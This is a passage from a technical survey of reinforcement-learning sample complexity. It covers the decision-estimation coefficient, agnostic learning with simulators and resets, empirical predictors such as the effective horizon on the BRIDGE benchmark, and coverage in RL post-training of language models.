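The terms containing the AEC can dominate for a very long time. Wagenmaker and Foster prove that an algorithm can be within a factor of two of the best regret on every model, and also identify a near-optimal allocation with sufficient probability, only if log T is at least of the order of a restricted AEC. In the example, an algorithm with such low regret can use the tests only about log T times but has to try about N of them, so log T must be at least about N. With a hundred tests, this requires about e¹⁰⁰, or 10⁴³, rounds, ignoring constants. An algorithm might have low average regret without reliably identifying the allocation, but Wagenmaker and Foster prove a similar bound for such algorithms if their regret also has a bounded second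 moment.

For MDPs with finitely many states, earlier algorithms reached the best rate only when the number of episodes was doubly exponential in the number of states. If every transition has at least some minimum probability, a variant of AE² reduces the extra terms to a polynomial in S, A, H and the inverse gap, multiplied by √(log T). The log T term dominates once log T exceeds a polynomial, which can still take exponentially many episodes. For realistic numbers of episodes, a worst-case bound may therefore be more informative than the best rate for the individual environment.

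### When the true environment is outside the class

Suppose a learner's class contains two models of a three-armed bandit. In both, the third arm always fails and the other two succeed with probabilities 0.6 and 0.5, but the models differ on which of the two is better. In fact, the third arm succeeds 90% of the time. Under both models, pulling it earns nothing and doesn't help tell the models apart, so E2D never pulls it and loses at least 0.3 expected reward per round. The DEC of the class is small, but the upper bound doesn't apply because it assumes that the true model is in the class (realizability). The lower bound still holds because it concerns models in the class.

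One could restore realizability by taking ℳ to be the set of all MDPs. The theorems would then apply, but with many states both the DEC and the estimation error would be too large for the bounds to be useful. One could instead use models that leave part of the environment unspecified, but the learner would then compete only with the best guaranteed reward.

Agnostic reinforcement learning assumes only that the environment is an MDP. The learner receives a set of policies Π, for example all policies that a neural network can express, and has to find one nearly as good as the best in Π. *When is Agnostic Reinforcement Learning Statistically Tractable?* restates a result that some policy sets require at least on the order of min{Aᴴ, |Π|, SA}/ε² samples, even with a simulator. Simple methods nearly match this bound. For instance, the learner can play random actions and evaluate each policy on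 the trajectories that agree with it. With two actions and twenty steps, about one trajectory in a million agrees with a given policy.

The spanning capacity of Π can be much smaller than this minimum. The spanning capacity is the largest number of state-action pairs that the policies in Π can reach at a single step of any deterministic MDP. Suppose each policy takes action 1 in a single state and action 0 everywhere else. There may be billions of such policies, but with twenty steps the spanning capacity is only 21, because a trajectory can leave the default path at most once. With a simulator, learning requires at least on the order of C/ε² samples and at most on the order of HC·log|Π|/ε², where C is the spanning capacity.

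Without a simulator, this upper bound fails. In the counterexample, one of 2²ᴴ combination locks is drawn at the start of each episode. The agent can see which lock it faces, unlike in a mixture of MDPs with a hidden choice, but it almost never meets the same lock twice. With a simulator, it could return to the same lock. The states also don't show whether the agent has already made a mistake. The number of episodes needed for an accuracy of ε = 2^(−√H) is exponential in H, although the logarithm of the spanning capacity is only of order √H·log H.

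The same work shows that learning is possible when the policy class has bounded spanning capacity and also satisfies a second condition, the sunflower property. Neither condition is sufficient alone. The sunflower property requires a small set of core policies such that every policy in Π behaves like a core policy on any stretch of a trajectory that avoids a few special states. The learner uses data from the core policies to evaluate all the others and estimates the effect of the special states separately. No known condition is both necessary and sufficient for learning without a simulator.

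### Simulators and better starting points

The spanning capacity describes the worst MDP, but learning can still be hard when the actual MDP has a small coverability coefficient. *The Role of Environment Access in Agnostic Reinforcement Learning* (Krishnamurthy, Li and Sekhari, 2025) proves this by constructing locks with a coverability coefficient of 2 that require a number of queries exponential in H, even with a full simulator.

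Each hidden state of such a lock appears as one of many images. At each step after the first, there are 2ᴴ images of the good state and 2²ᴴ of the bad one, so an image that the agent picks at random almost always shows the bad state. By contrast, an agent with a suitable class 𝒬 of value functions that contains Q⋆ can learn from a number of samples polynomial in the coverability coefficient and log|𝒬|. It needs only a local simulator, which lets it return to states it has already visited.

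Letting a learner also start episodes from a reset distribution μ that covers the important states is still not enough. In another lock by Krishnamurthy and colleagues, a reset leads to the bad state with probability ½, to the good state with probability ¼ and to a decoy with probability ¼. The decoy works like the good state, except that the opposite last action earns the reward. Any fixed sequence of actions from a reset therefore earns a reward with probability exactly ½. As in the lock-like mixtures, the cases cancel and the learner learns nothing about the secret.

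The agent can tell a decoy from a good state if it can return to the same image and try both actions. Krishnamurthy and colleagues use this idea to learn Block MDPs from polynomially many samples. In a Block MDP, each image belongs to exactly one of a small number of hidden states.

*The Sample Complexity of Policy Learning with μ-Resets* (Li, 2026) settles the case where Π contains the optimal policy. In the table, μ "covers" policies or transitions if each of them gives every state at most a constant times its probability under μ. A set of policies is complete if, for every policy in it and every step, it also contains a policy that takes the best action at that step, assuming the original policy is followed afterwards.

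| What μ covers | Policy set Π | Growth with H |
|---|---|---|
| Policies in Π | no assumption | exponential |
| All policies | contains the optimal policy | exponential |
| All single transitions | contains the optimal policy | exponential in √H |
| Policies in Π | complete | polynomial |
| All single transitions, plus a local simulator, in a Block MDP | no assumption | polynomial |

The lower bounds in the table apply to deterministic algorithms that return a policy from Π. Li obtains the rate with √H by splitting the horizon into √H blocks and learning the last block first. Random actions within a block multiply the number of samples by A^√H, and errors grow by at most a constant factor C from one block to the next. The total number of samples is of order (AC)^(2√H)/ε², up to smaller factors. For a hundred steps, two actions and C = 2, the numerator is about 10¹², compared with 10³⁰ for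 random actions over the whole horizon.

These results are consistent with the DEC theorems, which assume a known model class. Krishnamurthy and colleagues derive their lower bounds from the interactive framework of Chen, Foster and colleagues, which also yields the DEC bounds. A small set of policies limits what the learner may return, but it does little to narrow down which environments are possible.

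## Simulation studies of whether the measures predict the data agents use

The theorems so far concern the worst environment in a class, and many of the algorithms in their proofs are too slow to run. Practitioners mostly train neural networks that explore largely at random. Since 2022, researchers have computed theoretical measures on specific environments and compared them with how much data trained agents needed. The best predictor they found, the effective horizon, measures how hard an environment is for an agent that explores at random.

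### Three measures on small grid worlds

Conserva and Rauber (2022), in *Hardness in Markov Decision Processes*, compared three measures that a computer can calculate efficiently for an MDP with a known table of states:

- The diameter is the average number of steps an agent needs to get from one state to another by the best route, for the pair of states where this takes longest.
- The environmental value norm is the largest standard deviation of the next state's value, over all states and actions.
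- The third measure adds up 1/gap over all suboptimal actions in all states. The gap is the reward the agent loses by taking that action once and then acting optimally.

In a corridor of ten cells, an agent that moves one cell per step needs nine steps to get from one end to the other, so the diameter is 9. The diameter rises to 18 if each move fails half the time and leaves the agent in place, and to 90 if 90% of moves fail.

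The main experiment used a grid world in which the agent can move forward or turn and earns a reward in a few states. Conserva and Rauber varied how often a random action replaced the agent's choice, how often the agent stayed where it was, and the number of states. They tuned a near-optimal agent for each version and compared the growth of its regret with that of each measure.

No measure followed the regret in every case. When moves became less reliable, the diameter rose much faster than the regret. Unreliable moves make states harder to reach, but they also make the agent's choices matter less, which makes values easier to estimate. The value norm, which reflects only this second effect, fell. When the number of states grew, the diameter rose roughly linearly, while the regret rose faster. These comparisons concern only the shapes of the curves, because Conserva and Rauber rescaled every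 measure before plotting it.

They also released a benchmark, Colosseum, with twenty MDPs for each of four settings, chosen to vary in diameter and value norm. In one setting, the optimistic algorithm UCRL2 had higher regret on MDPs where both measures were high. Posterior sampling did badly in the settings without episodes, partly because it often used up its ten minutes of computing time before completing a quarter of the 500,000 steps. None of the three measures accounts for computing time.

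### A table for every game

*Bridging Reinforcement Learning Theory and Practice with the Effective Horizon* (Laidlaw, Russell and Dragan, 2023) reports a similar test on common benchmark games for deep reinforcement learning. Its dataset, BRIDGE, contains 155 deterministic MDPs: 67 from Atari games, 55 from levels of Procgen games and 33 from MiniGrid grid worlds. The MDPs have 3 to 18 actions, horizons of 10 to 200 steps, and from tens to tens of millions of states.

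Calculating theoretical bounds for a game requires a complete table of its states, transitions and rewards. Laidlaw and colleagues wrote a program that tries every action in every reachable state, records the result, and then merges states that look the same and have the same consequences. To keep the tables manageable, they cut the games short and, in most Atari games, made each action last 30 frames, or half a second. Many games appear in several lengths (Breakout has eight), so the 155 MDPs are not independent test cases.

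Laidlaw and colleagues then trained two standard algorithms on every MDP for up to five million timesteps. PPO directly adjusts the probability of each action, while DQN learns Q-values and usually takes the action with the highest Q-value. Both explore by acting partly at random. The empirical sample complexity is the number of timesteps before an algorithm first finds an optimal policy. They took the median of five runs and kept the best result from a few training settings. PPO solved 95 of the MDPs and DQN solved 117.

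### The effective horizon

Suppose an agent rates each action by the average total reward it would earn if it took that action and then acted at random for the rest of the episode. The tables unexpectedly showed that always taking the highest-rated action is optimal in 104 of the 155 MDPs. PPO solved 77% of these MDPs but only 29% of the others.

Laidlaw and colleagues built a simple algorithm called GORP (Greedy Over Random Policy) on this idea. It fixes the agent's actions one step at a time. At each step, it tries every sequence of k actions, follows each with random actions until the end of the episode, and averages the total reward over m episodes. It then keeps the first action of the sequence with the highest average. With A actions and a horizon of H, this takes H²·Aᵏ·m timesteps.

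Let m_k be the smallest m that gives GORP at least an even chance of finding an optimal policy. The effective horizon is

E = min over k of (k + log_A m_k),

where log_A is the logarithm to base A. GORP therefore needs H²·Aᴱ timesteps if it uses the best k. Trying all action sequences takes a number of timesteps that grows like Aᴴ, so the effective horizon replaces the full horizon in the exponent.

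In the twenty-step combination lock with two actions and a single reward at the end, random actions after a correct first action open the lock about one time in 524,000. GORP therefore needs hundreds of thousands of episodes per action to distinguish the correct first action from the wrong one. Longer sequences don't help much. E is close to 20, and GORP needs hundreds of millions of timesteps.

Suppose every correct action earns a reward of 1. A correct first action then always leads to a total of at least 1, and a wrong one to a total of 0. One episode per action is enough, so k = 1, m = 1 and E = 1, and GORP needs only 800 timesteps. If the agent receives all these rewards at the end of the episode, E is still 1, because GORP uses only the total.

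An agent that learns from its failures opens the original lock far sooner, so the effective horizon doesn't give a lower bound on the timesteps every algorithm needs in this environment. But Laidlaw and colleagues prove that for every algorithm, there is some MDP with effective horizon at most E on which the algorithm needs on the order of H²·Aᴱ/E timesteps. In the MDPs they use for this proof, every sequence of actions leads to a different state, so an agent can't tell from a failure which action was wrong.

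Even with a complete table, they could only bound the effective horizon from above. For each k and m, they worked backwards from the last step to bound the probability that GORP makes a mistake, then searched for the smallest m that keeps this bound below ½. For the first 50 steps of the Atari game Freeway, which has three actions, the effective horizon is at most 8.1. This gives a bound of about 18 million timesteps, compared with about 10²⁵ for trying all action sequences. PPO and DQN each needed fewer than 1.5 million.

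### How well the bounds predicted PPO and DQN

Laidlaw and colleagues compared the effective horizon with four other bounds:

- The worst-case bound is the cost of trying half of all action sequences.
- The covering-length bound counts how long an agent acting at random takes to try every action in every state.
- The planning-window bound is H²·Aᵂ, where W is the number of steps an agent has to look ahead if it ignores all later rewards.
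- The systematic-exploration bound is S·A·H, where S is the number of states. It comes from an optimistic algorithm that keeps going to parts of the environment it hasn't seen.

Each cell in the table gives the result for PPO, then for DQN. The rank correlation is 1 if a bound ranks the environments in the same order as the algorithm's actual data use, and 0 if the two orders are unrelated. It covers only the environments that the algorithm solved. The typical error is the median factor by which the bound differs from the actual number of timesteps. The last column shows how often a bound correctly predicted whether the algorithm would solve an environment.

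| Predictor | Rank correlation | Typical error (factor) | Correct predictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worst case | 0.24 / 0.15 | 72 billion / 55 billion | 63% / 76% |
| Covering length | 0.35 / 0.27 | 6.3 million / 3.9 million | 72% / 85% |
| Planning window | 0.69 / 0.58 | 110,000 / 80,000 | 75% / 85% |
| Systematic exploration | 0.26 / 0.31 | 20 / 31 | 67% / 77% |
| Effective horizon | 0.81 / 0.74 | 31 / 67 | 86% / 86% |
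| Data use of the other algorithm | 0.77 / 0.77 | 2.3 / 2.3 | 85% / 99% |

The effective horizon predicts how environments rank by PPO's or DQN's data use about as well as the other algorithm's data use does. The systematic-exploration bound has the smallest typical error of the five bounds, but it is a poor guide to which environments are harder. It is also hardly better at predicting success than a rule that always predicts success, which would be right 61% of the time for PPO and 75% for DQN. For DQN, the effective horizon is only one percentage point better than two older bounds at predicting success, and its main advantage is in ranking the environments that DQN solves.

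Changing one feature of a game is a better test of whether a low effective horizon makes it easy than a correlation across games. Laidlaw and colleagues made 77 versions of the MiniGrid environments by adding rewards, such as for approaching the goal or opening a door, that leave the best policy unchanged. The correlation between the predicted and actual change in data use was 0.48 for PPO and 0.35 for DQN using the effective horizon, and 0.20 for PPO and 0.70 for DQN using the planning window. The worst-case, covering-length and systematic-exploration bounds don't depend on the rewards, so they predict no change.

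The effective horizon also does not account for an agent's ability to apply what it learns in one state to similar states. In a 30-step version of Pong, GORP needed more than 80 million timesteps, while PPO and DQN each needed fewer than 500,000. Laidlaw and colleagues suggest that the neural networks learn to hit the ball once and reuse the skill in later rounds, whereas GORP learns every step separately.

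Experiments of this kind can show whether the games researchers use resemble the worst case. Most games in BRIDGE do not, because their effective horizon is much shorter than the full horizon. The experiments can't test a minimax lower bound, because PPO's success on 95 selected games doesn't rule out failure on others in the same class.

### Environments with random outcomes

GORP learns a fixed sequence of actions, which rarely works if outcomes are random. In *The Effective Horizon Explains Deep RL Performance in Stochastic Environments*, Laidlaw, Zhu and colleagues (2023) therefore modified every game in BRIDGE so that the previous action has a 25% chance of repeating at each step. In more than half of the modified games, an agent can still come close to the best possible reward by rating actions as if it would act at random afterwards.

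Their new algorithm, SQIRL, also explores at random, but it trains a neural network to predict the total reward from the current state and action. It can therefore estimate values in states it has never seen before. The stochastic effective horizon is

min over k of [ k + log_A(1/Δ_k²) ],

where Δ_k is the smallest difference in any state between the highest and second-highest ratings after looking k steps ahead. This definition requires that acting on the ratings is optimal. With four actions, k = 1 and a difference of 0.1, the formula gives 4.3. Halving the difference adds exactly 1, so the agent needs about four times as much data.

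PPO solved 96 of the 155 modified games, DQN 76, SQIRL 69 and GORP 26. SQIRL never solved a game on which both PPO and DQN failed. Across the games that both algorithms in a pair solved, the rank correlation of their data use was 0.83 for SQIRL and PPO, 0.56 for SQIRL and DQN, and 0.48 for PPO and DQN.

These correlations compare algorithms with each other, not with a bound calculated in advance, so they are indirect evidence that deep reinforcement learning succeeds for the same reasons as SQIRL. The comparison also favours SQIRL, because Laidlaw and colleagues searched for the best k and number of episodes separately for each game, while they tuned PPO and DQN only slightly.

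### The missing test of the decision-estimation coefficient

Neither the BRIDGE studies nor Conserva and Rauber computed the DEC, so their results provide no direct evidence on whether it predicts how much data agents use.

The DEC is also harder to test in this way because it describes a class of environments, while BRIDGE and Colosseum compare individual ones. If the class contains only Freeway, the DEC is 0. If it contains all MDPs with the same number of states, actions and steps as the 50-step version of Freeway, which has about 34,000 states, then Freeway has the same DEC as a game of that size that rewards only one exact sequence of actions.

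For such classes, the DEC is between order HSA/γ and order H²SA/γ. It would therefore rank the games roughly as the systematic-exploration bound does, and that bound's correlation with actual data use was only 0.26 for PPO and 0.31 for DQN. A more informative test would need a narrower class that describes what the agent already knows about the game. Computing the DEC for that class would require solving a minimax game, which is computationally demanding.

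### Starting from a pretrained model

An agent that starts with some skill relies less on chance to succeed. If a policy picks the correct action in the twenty-step lock 90% of the time, it opens the lock in 12% of episodes, while random actions open it in about one in a million. Laidlaw, Russell and Dragan tested this effect by starting PPO from pretrained policies in 82 of the BRIDGE environments. They trained the Atari policies on recordings of human play and the Procgen policies on other levels. When they replaced GORP's random actions with the pretrained policy, the effective horizon predicted the change in PPO's data use well. The covering length, the only other bound that depends on the starting policy, was very inaccurate.

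The same question has become important for language models. Developers pretrain a model to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in a large body of text, then often use reinforcement learning to reward correct answers. Each token is an action, and the state is the text so far. Random tokens would practically never form a correct solution, so exploration depends on the answers the pretrained model already tends to give. *Primitives and Paths* (2026), a paper on predicting the results of this training, describes the common finding that models trained with reinforcement learning do better than their base models when both get only a few attempts per problem, but that the base models often catch up when both get many.

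Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *The Coverage Principle*, measure what a pretrained model can already do with its coverage profile:

Cov_N = probability that π(y|x)/π̂(y|x) ≥ N.

Here x is a random prompt, y is a response drawn from a reference distribution π, and π̂ is the pretrained model. The coverage profile is the share of reference responses that π̂ is at least N times less likely to produce than π is, so lower values are better. Unlike the coverability coefficient for MDPs, it describes a single model.

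Suppose there are ten problems, each with one reference solution. Model 1 gives the reference solution with probability ½ on nine of the problems and with probability 1 in 10,000 on the tenth. Model 2 gives it with probability 0.21 on every problem. The average logarithmic loss is about 1.5 for both models. With one attempt per problem, model 1 gets 45% correct on average and model 2 gets 21%. With a hundred attempts, model 2 almost certainly finds all ten solutions, while model 1 usually misses the tenth. The coverage profile at N = 100 reflects this difference, since it is 0.1 for model 1 and 0 for model 2.

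Chen and colleagues prove that this quantity determines, up to constants, how far a model falls short of the reference if it makes on the order of N attempts and keeps the best. They also trained models on a graph reasoning task, where the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the training distribution kept falling but coverage sometimes got worse. For large N, coverage predicted better than the divergence whether at least one of N attempts would succeed, while for small N the two predicted this about equally well.

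This experiment measures success with repeated attempts, not the resources reinforcement learning requires, though Chen and colleagues cite earlier work that found a strong link between the two. Coverage has a practical limitation similar to the effective horizon's, because calculating it requires the exact probabilities of the reference distribution, which researchers know for an artificial task but not for ordinary text. *Beyond Validation Loss* (2026) extends this research to robots, examining how coverage changes while a robot's policy is pretrained and how coverage affects later training.

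In *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models*, Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues (2026) tested how a model's initial chance of producing the rewarded text affects reinforcement learning. They rewarded the model only for producing a particular film quotation in full. Before reinforcement learning, they trained some copies of the model to produce the quotation more often and others to produce it almost never. The first group learned quickly, but the second never produced the quotation, so it received no reward and learned nothing.

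Unmodified models showed a similar pattern. A model that started with a success rate of about 3.5% learned the task after a plateau of 40 training steps, while a smaller one that started at about 0.5% did not learn it. The models also differ in size and design, so this comparison does not establish a threshold. The modified copies are better evidence because they start from the same model. Clay and colleagues saw the same dependence on starting probability with one competition mathematics problem.

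The result changed when Clay and colleagues gave partial credit. For the quotation, the reward depended on how many edits would turn the model's output into the target. For the mathematics problem, the model earned credit for correct intermediate steps. They report that with such rewards, reinforcement learning can teach a model behaviour that it almost never showed before training. The same happens in the combination lock when every correct action earns a reward. Coverage of the complete answer is therefore a poor guide to how much data reinforcement learning needs when the model also earns rewards for partial progress.
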